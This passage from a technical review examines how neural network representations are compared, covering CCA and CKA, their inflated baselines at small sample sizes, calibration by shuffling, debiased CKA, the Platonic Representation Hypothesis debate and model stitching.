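Kornblith and colleagues' most general objection to CCA is a theorem about similarity measures that are unchanged by any invertible linear map of the representations. If two representations X and Y of n inputs both have rank n, such a measure must give them the same score when it compares each with any third representation. Having rank n means that a representation's rows are linearly independent, which requires a width of at least n.

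This follows because, when X and Y each have n independent rows, some invertible matrix A gives XA = Y. Multiplying by A doesn't change the measure, so it scores X and Y as identical. Centring makes the rows add up to zero, which lowers the highest possible rank to n − 1, but the same argument works from width n − 1 upwards. With 600 athlete sentences and a model of width 4,096, any two networks whose representations have full rank would get a perfect CCA score, whatever they had learned.

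The problem begins before the width reaches n. Each column of a centred matrix with 600 rows lies in a space of 599 dimensions. If two networks of width 512 have full rank, their column spaces must share at least 512 + 512 − 599 = 425 dimensions. At least 425 of the 512 correlations are then exactly 1, and the average is at least 0.83 even if the representations are otherwise unrelated.

The theorem does not apply to CKA, because stretching a representation along one direction can change its CKA score. CKA still needs a correction for sample size, since the ordinary version also rises towards 1 for unrelated data as the width grows.

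### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a practical test. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

They repeated the test on ten transformer translation models with 12 sublayers each. The results depended on where in a sublayer they took the representation, so the table gives the range over four places.

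| Measure | Correct matches, image classifiers (%) | Correct matches, transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2 | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
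| CKA, RBF kernel, σ = 0.4 × median | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

On the image classifiers, CKA matched layers almost perfectly, while the CCA measures did about as well as guessing or worse. CKA needs its denominator, because without it a layer can score as the best match just by having large activations. The kernel width also matters, since the RBF version found only 80.6% of the matches when σ was 0.2 times the median distance.

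On transformers, by contrast, every measure did much better than chance, and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four places. The transformer layers all had the same width, and the data had tens of thousands of rows. CCA may therefore have failed on image classifiers more because their layers differed in width and were wide relative to the number of images than because of a general weakness. When inputs are plentiful, the test gives little reason to prefer linear CKA.

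A measure that passes the test can rank layers correctly within one architecture, provided that layers at the same depth really are the most similar. Passing does not show that the size of the scores is meaningful, because a measure that gave 0.31 to every matching layer and 0.30 to all the others would pass. Because the copies differ only in their random seed, the test also cannot show whether a measure detects differences in what two networks have learned.

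A measure could even pass by responding to the architecture. Layers at the same depth have the same number of channels and take input from equally large parts of the image, whatever the network has learned. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found with SVCCA that a trained and an untrained network with the same architecture can be more alike than two trained networks with different architectures. CKA grouped their networks by architecture in much the same way. Kornblith and colleagues have some evidence against this worry for image classifiers. The early layers of networks trained on two different image datasets had similar representations, but they were much less similar to those of untrained networks.

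Wu and colleagues tested similarity measures on 35 vision models from several families, each defined by its architecture and training method. For each measure, they calculated how far the average similarity within a family exceeded the average between families, in units of the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91, both well above linear regression, which is more flexible. They consider this separation a success, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues treat the same sensitivity to architecture as a warning. This sensitivity helps identify what kind of network produced a representation, but makes it harder to tell whether two different architectures have learned the same thing.

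Comparisons within one architecture are more reliable, especially when a second method confirms them. Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier deeper by repeating its layers. Accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 91.3% with 66. CKA showed that more than half of the layers in the deepest network had almost the same representation as the last layer. This matched the accuracy of probes, which stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

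*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* used CKA to study why networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. The paper trained classifiers on five kinds of image, then on five others, and compared each layer before and after the second stage. The later layers changed most. Resetting those layers to their earlier weights raised accuracy on the first five kinds, while resetting the same number of early layers helped much less. This links the forgetting to the changes in the later layers, which the CKA scores alone could not do.

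## Correcting similarity scores for sample size, width and outliers

A similarity score, like a probe's accuracy, needs a baseline. A measure's null baseline is the score it gives to unrelated representations. For CKA, this score can be 0.9 when the layers are wide and there are few inputs.

Baselines have become central to the debate about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. One of their tests used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed each picture and a language model processed its caption, so row i of both matrices belonged to the same pair. The researchers compared the layers of the two models and kept the highest score. Better language models tended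 to score higher when similarity was measured by how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared.

Better models are usually wider and deeper. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that width and depth can each raise similarity scores on their own.

### Why unrelated representations score high

Let X and Y each contain n rows of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of the table XXᵀ is the dot product of a row with itself. It is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. The other entries are sums of d products that are positive as often as negative, so they average 0 and their squares average d. CKA adds up the products of matching entries in the two tables and divides by the tables' norms:

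sum of products ≈ nd², all of it from the diagonals,

product of the norms ≈ nd² + n²d,

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d/(n + d).

This is a rough calculation, not a published theorem. It agrees with an approximation that Murphy and colleagues take from earlier work on the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA. For two representations of equal width, that approximation gives d/(n + d + 1).

The baseline is high because every input resembles itself in both networks, and CKA counts this as agreement. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this problem because an input is never its own neighbour, which leaves n − 1 possible neighbours. If the representations are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in X has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being one of its k nearest neighbours in Y. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1) at any width.

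| Inputs | CKA of unrelated representations, d = 1,000 | Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours, any width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

With the 600 athlete sentences and two models of width 4,096, the formula gives a CKA of 0.87 for unrelated representations. Real activations usually have a lower baseline, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. The same formula works for them with d replaced by the effective dimension (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions. A layer of width 4,096 with an effective dimension of 50 would have a baseline of 0.08 on the athlete sentences. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline on the actual activations instead of calculating it from the width.

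Gröger and colleagues found that, on random data, Procrustes similarity also rose with width, while RSA stayed near 0 and SVCCA hardly changed. PWCCA approached its maximum once the layer width was about equal to the number of samples.

Murphy and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons between networks and brains. They compared the layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same images. The recordings were functional MRI scans for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, for 1,854. Plain CKA rose from early to late layers even when they shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the images, so the rise alone does not show that later layers are more like the brain. The real data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled data for MRI, and the same for MEG. A corrected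 version of CKA gave zero for all the shuffled data, a small positive score for the real MRI data and no positive score for the real MEG data.

### Taking the best of many layers

Researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, because they don't know in advance which layers correspond. The highest of many chance scores is above their average, and the gap grows with the number of comparisons. If the chance scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 100 scores from two 10-layer networks lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For two 50-layer networks, which give 2,500 pairs, it lies 3.5 standard deviations above. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove that, even when the scores are not independent, the expected excess is at most proportional to σ√(log M) for M pairs,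 where σ measures the spread of the chance scores.

The search distorts some measures more than others. For ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.0098 and the standard deviation is about 0.001, assuming that the inputs contribute independently. The best of 2,500 chance scores would then be only about 0.013. With CKA, baselines can vary widely between layers, so taking the maximum favours the layers with the highest baselines.

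### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline from the data. To compare two models by their best pair of layers, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model, using the same new order in all its layers. Each picture now goes with a random caption, although every matrix still contains the same vectors.
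3. Recompute all the scores and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new random order each time.
5. Sort T and the shuffled maxima together and find the threshold τ that at most 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 values.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of shuffles and k is the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as T. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.005. For a single pair of layers, the same steps work without taking a maximum.

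Each shuffled run has to repeat the whole search for the highest-scoring pair of layers. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair separately and took the maximum afterwards, the scores of unrelated networks still rose with depth. The extra computation is modest for CKA, because shuffling only reorders tables that already exist. Their 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card.

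Step 6 is necessary because width also inflates the scores of related representations. Suppose half of the variance of every activation comes from a signal that two networks share, and the rest is independent noise. Their CKA would be 0.25 at any width with unlimited inputs, but for n inputs, arithmetic like that above gives (0.25n + d)/(n + d). The table shows the result for 1,000 inputs, with the null baseline as the threshold.

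| Width | CKA if unrelated | CKA with the shared signal | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Rescaling the raw scores removes the large apparent increase in agreement as networks get wider, but it also magnifies errors. At width 4,000, the baseline leaves only the range from 0.80 to 1, so an error of 0.01 in the raw score becomes 0.05. Using more inputs avoids this problem by lowering the baseline.

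The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If several come from the same video or document, the researcher has to shuffle the inputs from each source as a unit, or shuffle only within each source.

A calibrated score above 0 also doesn't show that two networks have learned the same thing. Shuffling destroys any similarity that both networks inherit from their inputs, so the shuffled baseline doesn't include it and calibration doesn't remove it. Two unrelated random networks can therefore score above 0 when they process the same inputs, although Gröger and colleagues report a case where calibrated CKA stayed at zero. If the inputs have p independent dimensions of equal variance and both networks are random linear maps to width d, their CKA with unlimited inputs is about d/(d + p). This approaches 1 as d grows, because wide random maps roughly preserve the distances between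 inputs. Researchers therefore also need to compare untrained networks.

### Debiased CKA and centered kernel distance

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables, so one remedy is to leave them out. Kornblith and colleagues did this in an updated version of their paper, with a formula from earlier work by Song and colleagues. Let K and L be the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of n ones. Debiased CKA replaces the sum of products with

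H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The second and third terms do the centring without multiplying any input by itself. The score is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) H(L, L)), which is close to 0 for unrelated representations and can be negative. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, it agreed closely with CKA calibrated by shuffling. The score does not correct for a search over layers.

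Debiased CKA still has some bias. H is unbiased, meaning its average over many random samples of inputs equals the true value for all possible inputs, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) report a proof in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

No estimator of CKA from samples of a fixed size can have the right average for every input distribution. To see why, suppose there are only a few kinds of input, with probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on. The probability of drawing a particular sample is a product of these numbers, so the average of any estimator over all samples of that size is a polynomial in them. CKA contains a division and a square root, so in general it isn't a polynomial.

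Xiong and colleagues study a distance that needs no division. They divide each table of dot products by the number of activations and centre it. If k and h are the resulting tables for all possible inputs, the squared centered kernel distance (CKD) is

CKD² = ⟨k, k⟩ + ⟨h, h⟩ − 2⟨k, h⟩,

where ⟨k, h⟩ is the average product of matching entries. This is the average squared difference between the tables. It contains only sums of averaged products, so it has an unbiased estimator, which leaves out every term in which the same input occurs twice. In ⟨k, k⟩ and ⟨h, h⟩ it also leaves out terms in which the same neuron occurs twice. This second correction matters when the activations are themselves a sample, as in brain recordings that capture only a small fraction of the neurons.

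With n inputs and d₁ and d₂ neurons sampled from the two systems, let ε = 1/n + 1/d₁ + 1/d₂. Xiong and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is at most

C (CKD² ε + ε²),

where C depends on how extreme the activations can be. The typical error is the square root of the variance. It therefore shrinks in proportion to √ε when the two systems clearly differ, and in proportion to ε when they are almost identical. The number of dimensions of the input space doesn't appear in the rate, so natural images need not require more samples than simple stimuli.

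With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.03. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.0201, while using 1,000 of each lowers it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend using about as many inputs as neurons, and they found the same pattern in trained image classifiers and in recordings from macaques. This would be bad advice for plain CKA, whose baseline is 0.5 when n equals d and all directions vary equally.

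CKD has its own drawbacks. Unlike CKA, it changes with the overall scale of either representation. It also has no fixed value for unrelated representations, so a single distance is hard to interpret. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD's error is easier to predict than CKA's, not that CKD is a better measure.

### When a few inputs decide the score

None of these corrections addresses the influence of extreme inputs. Davari and colleagues (2022) showed that CKA is sensitive to shifting a subset of the points. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari's group could change the score almost at will without altering what the network does.

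For example, suppose a layer represents 1,000 inputs from two equally common classes with two activations. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. If a single point moves by 100 along the second axis, the first activation still separates the classes perfectly, and a next layer that reads only this activation gives the same output as before. But the CKA between the old and new representations is 0.10. If 100 points of one class move by 10 instead, the CKA is 0.22.

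Debiased CKA stays at exactly 1 when only the single point moves, because the large entry this creates lies on the diagonal. But when 100 points move together, its score drops to about 0.22 as well.

Outliers can also make unrelated representations look alike. For two unrelated representations of 1,000 inputs, each with a width of 512 and equal variance in all directions, plain CKA is about 0.34. If one input has a vector ten times as long as usual in both, CKA rises to about 0.83. This score would almost certainly be significant in a permutation test, because shuffling rarely pairs the two long vectors with each other. Language models do produce such vectors, which is why De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence. A simple check is to remove the inputs with the longest centred vectors and recompute the score.

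### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with pictures and captions on 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). They ranked the language models by performance and correlated this rank with the similarity score. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set with four of the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation with rank, raw score | After calibration |
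|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that convergence largely disappears under global measures, while agreement about neighbours remains. They instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs lie close to each other.

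Global similarity remained, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, but its growth with capability weakened. How much of that growth remains is uncertain. A correlation of 0.45 isn't negligible, but the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, and with 12 independent points a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. The widest model also had eight activations for every input, which can leave calibrated CKA with a narrow range and large errors. Using tens of thousands of pictures would give a more direct test, because the baseline would then be low for every model.

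The correction also hardly changes the main evidence for the original hypothesis, which came from nearest neighbours. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues had found only "a very weak trend" with CKA. The correction matters more for later studies that relied on global measures.

Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel (σ = 0.1) fell to about zero after calibration. But a kernel this narrow can hardly measure distances. Two inputs one unit apart have a kernel value of e⁻⁵⁰, so unless the distances are very small, both tables of kernel values are almost zero off the diagonal. With σ at 0.5 or more, Gröger and colleagues found significant agreement, although it did not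 keep growing with model size.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only the order of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on their size. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that uses only their order. It links the two closest inputs, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through other links, until n − 1 links join all n inputs in a tree. The score is the fraction of links that two representations' trees share, which would be about 2/n for unrelated representations.

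After calibration, this overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends to global structure. But their tree also reflects local structure, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. That may be why the score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. Counting only the longest links in each tree would be a better test of global agreement.

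They also tested distances directly, by giving each shared link the weight

exp(−|log(D_X/D_Y)|/τ),

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two representations, after scaling, and τ sets the tolerance. With τ = 1, neighbour overlap kept 85.6% of its value. It kept 39.2% with τ = 0.1 and 5.8% with τ = 0.01. The tree measure fell at almost the same rate, and the growth with model size flattened too. You and colleagues take this as evidence that distances converge much less than the pattern of links does.

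However, the strictest settings heavily penalise even small differences in length. With τ = 0.01, a link whose length differs by 5% counts for less than 1%. As a rough estimate, the three percentages are consistent with the lengths of shared links differing by about 16% on average. That might be fairly good agreement, or it might mean little, because distances between high-dimensional vectors often vary little anyway. The flattening of the trend is better evidence for their conclusion than the fall in the scores.

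Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why neighbours would agree when distances don't. They model a representation as

f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + noise.

The vector z records which attributes an input has, such as being an animal, and is the same for every model. The strengths m and the directions in A differ between models, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In a good model, the representations of two inputs that share many attributes have a large dot product whatever the details of m and A, so models agree on which inputs are neighbours. Exact distances depend on m and A, so they can differ between models. In support of this, Bangachev and colleagues report that features from sparse autoencoders often agree more across models than the representations they come from. They also found that language models and text embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as they would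 if the noise shrank with more training data.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random matrices explain why wider models have a higher CKA, because real representations are highly structured. They propose that wider models keep the directions of different attributes closer to perpendicular, which makes the models more alike. This could well happen, but it doesn't undermine calibration, because shuffling keeps all the structure within each representation and breaks only the pairing between them. The resulting baseline is therefore valid for those activations. Any genuine gain from width should appear above it, and Gröger and colleagues found little sign of one for global measures.

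### What to report with a similarity score

1. The number of inputs, the width of both layers, and how the researcher computed each row.
2. The measure and its settings, such as the kernel width or the number of neighbours, and whether CKA is plain or debiased.
3. The raw score, the average score after shuffling, and the calibrated score, from at least 200 shuffles that respect any groups among the inputs.
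4. The number of layer pairs in any search, with a baseline that includes the search.
5. The score on half of the inputs as well as on all of them. If plain CKA falls noticeably as inputs are added, part of it is inflation.
6. The score without the most extreme inputs.
7. The score for untrained networks of the same design on the same inputs.
8. For a claim about convergence, results from a neighbour measure and a distance-based measure, the size of the increase as well as its correlation with capability, and an uncertainty that reflects the number of models and not the number of pairs.

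## Same behaviour, different representations

A similarity score describes activations, even after all the corrections in the previous section. Researchers often take it as evidence about function, meaning which outputs a network gives for which inputs. A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions is enough to separate the two. It computes

y = W₂W₁x,

where x is the input and h = W₁x is the hidden representation. Replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ changes h to Gh but leaves every output the same, as the first section showed for any invertible matrix. If G stretches one activation tenfold, as in the earlier example with four points, two networks with identical outputs can have a CKA of 0.71. The opposite case is simpler. Keeping W₁ and changing W₂ gives two networks with identical representations and different outputs.

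### How much freedom a task leaves

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every choice of W₁ and W₂ that fits a given dataset as well as possible. These solutions can differ by more than the matrix G, because W₁ can also pass on aspects of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels them. In one small example, the network has to place items in a hierarchy. Some weights solve this task even though the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The dot products between these representations then don't reflect the hierarchy at all.

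In another experiment, networks drifted at random among weights that all give the lowest possible error. RSA correlations between unconstrained networks rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Predicting one hidden layer from another by linear regression worked best when the first layer carried many irrelevant features, because these gave the regression more predictors. A linear decoder fitted at the start of the drift soon failed, although the network's function had not changed.

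Nonlinear networks can also behave the same way with different representations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network (one that replaces negative numbers with zero) with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping every predicted label in the training set the same. This adjustment only had to preserve the labels, but other changes preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

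These results show only which representations are possible. Braun and colleagues don't address how a network would reach such weights, and gradient descent is unlikely to produce such contrived representations unprompted. But the results do mean that when two trained networks have similar representations, something other than their shared function must have made them similar.

### Why noise in the weights narrows the choice

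Braun and colleagues looked for requirements that would rule out the arbitrary solutions. In their linear networks, requiring robustness to noise in the weights rules them out, but requiring low error on new data or robustness to noise in the input does not.

A network with a single hidden unit shows why. Let w₁ = a and w₂ = 1/a, so that the output equals the input for every a. Noise of variance σ² in the input causes an average squared error of σ² whatever a is, because only the product w₂w₁ matters. Now suppose that each weight has independent noise of variance σ², written ε₁ and ε₂, and that x² averages 1. The product of the weights is then off by

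(1/a + ε₂)(a + ε₁) − 1 = ε₁/a + aε₂ + ε₁ε₂,

and the average squared error is σ²(a² + 1/a²) + σ⁴. For small σ this is about 2σ² when a = 1 and about 100σ² when a = 10. Noise in the weights therefore favours a = 1 or a = −1.

For larger networks, Braun and colleagues prove that suitably scaled weight noise favours the solutions with the smallest sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights. Rotating the hidden layer leaves this sum unchanged, but stretching it generally does not. All the best solutions therefore have the same table of dot products between the inputs' hidden activations, so their CKA with each other is 1. An L2 penalty on the weights also determines this table, but usually gives different values. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have a CKA below 1 if one is optimal under weight noise and the other under the L2 penalty.

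The experiments with ReLU networks mostly agreed with the proof. Rescaled, idle and duplicated units all made the network more sensitive to weight noise, although duplicates had a smaller effect because the noise in the copies partly averages out. Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for robust or small weights could explain why separately trained networks resemble each other. This seems plausible, but the proof covers only linear networks with one hidden layer.

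### Whether similarity measures follow behaviour

If representation and function can differ this much, it matters which differences a similarity measure responds to. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) require a measure to be sensitive to changes that affect behaviour and specific, meaning that it ignores changes that don't.

Their specificity test compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed. A measure should place a layer closer to the same layer in the other model than to distant layers in its own. Their sensitivity test deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and fitted a linear probe for sentiment to what remained. They counted the deletion as detected once the measured distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded the average distance between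 seeds on the same measure. Before any deletion, the probe's accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for chance.

| Measure | Comparison across seeds | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | Layer 7 is farther from its counterpart than from any other layer in its own model | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | Distinguishes layers that are four or five apart | About 85% | 70% |
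| Linear CKA | Distinguishes layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA fails the first test and CKA fails the second. The reason for CKA's failure is visible in its formula. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, the CKA between a representation and what is left of it after deletion is

√(Σ λᵢ² over the remaining components / Σ λᵢ² over all components).

Suppose one component has a variance of 10 and 100 others have a variance of 0.1 each. Deleting the 100 small ones removes half the total variance but lowers CKA only to √(100/101), or 0.995.

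Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a more general one. From a set of representations, they took the one with the highest probe accuracy as a reference. They used a rank correlation to check whether representations farther from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. Across 30,480 examples, Procrustes distance performed consistently well, while CCA and CKA showed the same weaknesses as before. Some comparisons replaced probe accuracy with the model's accuracy on data unlike its training data. The measures could sometimes predict this accuracy from representations of ordinary data, but on one set of models none did significantly better than chance.

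Probe accuracy is a questionable stand-in for behaviour because it shows what can be decoded, not what the network uses. Deleting components may ruin a new sentiment probe without changing BERT's own predictions. Two models can also have equal accuracy but make different mistakes. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, therefore compares similarity scores with differences in the models' predictions. It also uses groups of models designed to be similar within each group and different between groups. Linear CKA came close to the top in a test of this second kind by Wu and colleagues. Which measure ranks highest thus depends on how the test defines a real difference.

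Another weakness of the seed test is that it assumes two copies of a model should have similar representations because they behave alike. The linear network shows that they need not, so a large distance between two seeds may be correct.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015, tests whether one network can work with another's representation.

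1. Take the lower layers of network A and the upper layers of network B, and freeze their weights.
2. Put a small trainable layer, the stitcher, between them. It is often a linear map or a convolution.
3. Train the stitcher so that the combined network does the task as well as possible.
4. Divide the accuracy of the combined network by B's own accuracy.

Stitching can succeed even when alignment is low. For the two linear networks at the start of this section, the stitcher only has to learn G⁻¹, and the ratio is then 1, although their CKA can be 0.71. Similar representations still make stitching easier, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA.

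A high ratio doesn't show that the stitcher has recreated the representation B normally computes. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image classifiers and reached high accuracy even when A's layer came much later in the network than B's. By a late layer, A may have almost identified the object, so the stitcher only has to map each class to some vector that makes the rest of B give the right answer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that stitchers trained this way produce vectors far outside B's normal range. The resulting similarity scores could even be higher between a layer and other layers than between the layer and itself.

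*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* recommends direct matching, in which the stitcher learns to reproduce B's activations for the same inputs. Its experiments cover only image models. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that direct matching can be too strict because it penalises errors in directions that B's later layers ignore. It instead trains the stitcher so that B's later layers, up to the last one before the output, produce their usual activations.

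### What a successful stitch measures

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* explains that, when the stitcher learns from the task, a perfect stitch from A to B exists if and only if A's representation contains all the information about the task that B's does. This assumes that the stitcher can be as complex as necessary and that B's upper layers make the best possible use of their input.

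Real stitchers are limited, so the paper uses the idea of usable information. The allowed predictors are B's upper layers, either alone or with one of the available stitchers in front. The usable information that B's representation adds to A's is the loss of the best stitched network minus B's own loss, or zero if the stitched network does better. This explains the result of Hernandez and colleagues, since a late layer can contain everything about an image's class that an early layer does.

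Stitching in one direction is therefore not enough. A layer's input always stitches perfectly into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitcher. The reverse fails if the layer has discarded information about the task or if inverting the layer is too hard for the stitcher. The paper recommends stitching in both directions and reporting the lower ratio. The distant layers that Hernandez and colleagues stitched would probably do worse on this test, because a small stitcher can hardly reproduce the computation of many layers.

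*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This doesn't contradict the example with a changed W₂, because the two claims define function differently. Braun and colleagues define it as the network's outputs. The paper instead calls two representations functionally similar if they contain the same information about a task, even if one network doesn't use it. Changing W₂ alters the outputs but not this information. The guarantee also requires that the input fully determines the correct answer and that the two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, which a high CKA doesn't establish.

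### When a hard task leaves little choice

*Contravariance Theory* argues that this freedom disappears if the task is hard enough and the networks contain nothing superfluous. Its central argument relies on the kink in a ReLU unit's output, where the output stops being 0 and starts to rise as the input changes. Suppose one linear map turns A's activations into B's before the nonlinear function, and another does so one layer later. A linear map that loses no information cannot remove or move a kink, so the kinks occur for the same inputs in both networks. Each unit in A therefore matches a unit in B, apart from its scale.

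This theorem requires the linear relation to hold at two successive layers. Each unit the theorem covers must also switch on for some inputs and off for others, and the next layer must give it a nonzero weight. The difficulty of the task determines how many units meet the last two conditions. If no network of the same design can reach a given loss with fewer than m such units, then at least m of the layer's d units have a match.

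A second theorem shows that if a linear map relates the two networks at the last layer compared, their earlier layers must also match, unit by unit. The theorem requires a linear relation between complete vectors, so agreement on predicted labels is not enough. It also assumes that no layer contains redundant units and that the weights avoid certain exceptional combinations. These combinations have zero volume among all possible weights, but training doesn't produce weights at random, and the paper leaves open whether it favours the exceptions.

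Real networks match only approximately, and the version of the theorem for that case is much weaker. Its bound multiplies the squared mismatch at the last layer by L² for each layer further back. If L were 3 in each of ten layers, the total factor would be about 3.5 billion, and the bound would be useless unless the mismatch at the last layer were tiny. The paper doesn't calculate L for any real architecture.

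This is all consistent with Braun and colleagues' results. Their linear networks have no kinks, their two elephants preserved only the labels, and the second theorem rules out idle or duplicate units. Networks with matching units may still not have a high CKA, because copying one unit many times changes the dot products between inputs without adding a new kind of unit. The paper's suggestion that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot" therefore doesn't hold for ordinary CKA or RSA, as its own analysis of duplicates shows.

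For transformers, the paper predicts matching units inside the MLPs and matching attention heads, but only a linear relation in the residual stream. This is consistent with the rotations McCann found between copies of Pythia-70m. It is unknown whether trained networks are close enough to minimal. The paper argues that m is probably a substantial fraction of d, partly because larger language models keep improving, but measuring it would require pruning or similar experiments.

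### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that reached the same behaviour through two very different kinds of search. Each network draws a single picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input.

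The first kind came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose which ones to breed. Random mutations altered the weights of the networks that generated the images and occasionally added units and connections. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

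Because the inputs are positions, Kumar and colleagues could also display each hidden unit's activations as an image. In the Picbreeder network, these images become symmetric in the early layers and stay that way, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the images are an irregular patchwork, and left-right symmetry appears only at the output.

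Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight made the skull open and close its mouth, and another made it wink. In the other network, changing a weight distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. They aimed to pick examples that were favourable to each network but still typical, and they published the complete set.

Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation. They found the same contrast in two more Picbreeder images, including a butterfly that *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) discusses further, and in networks with only ReLU units.

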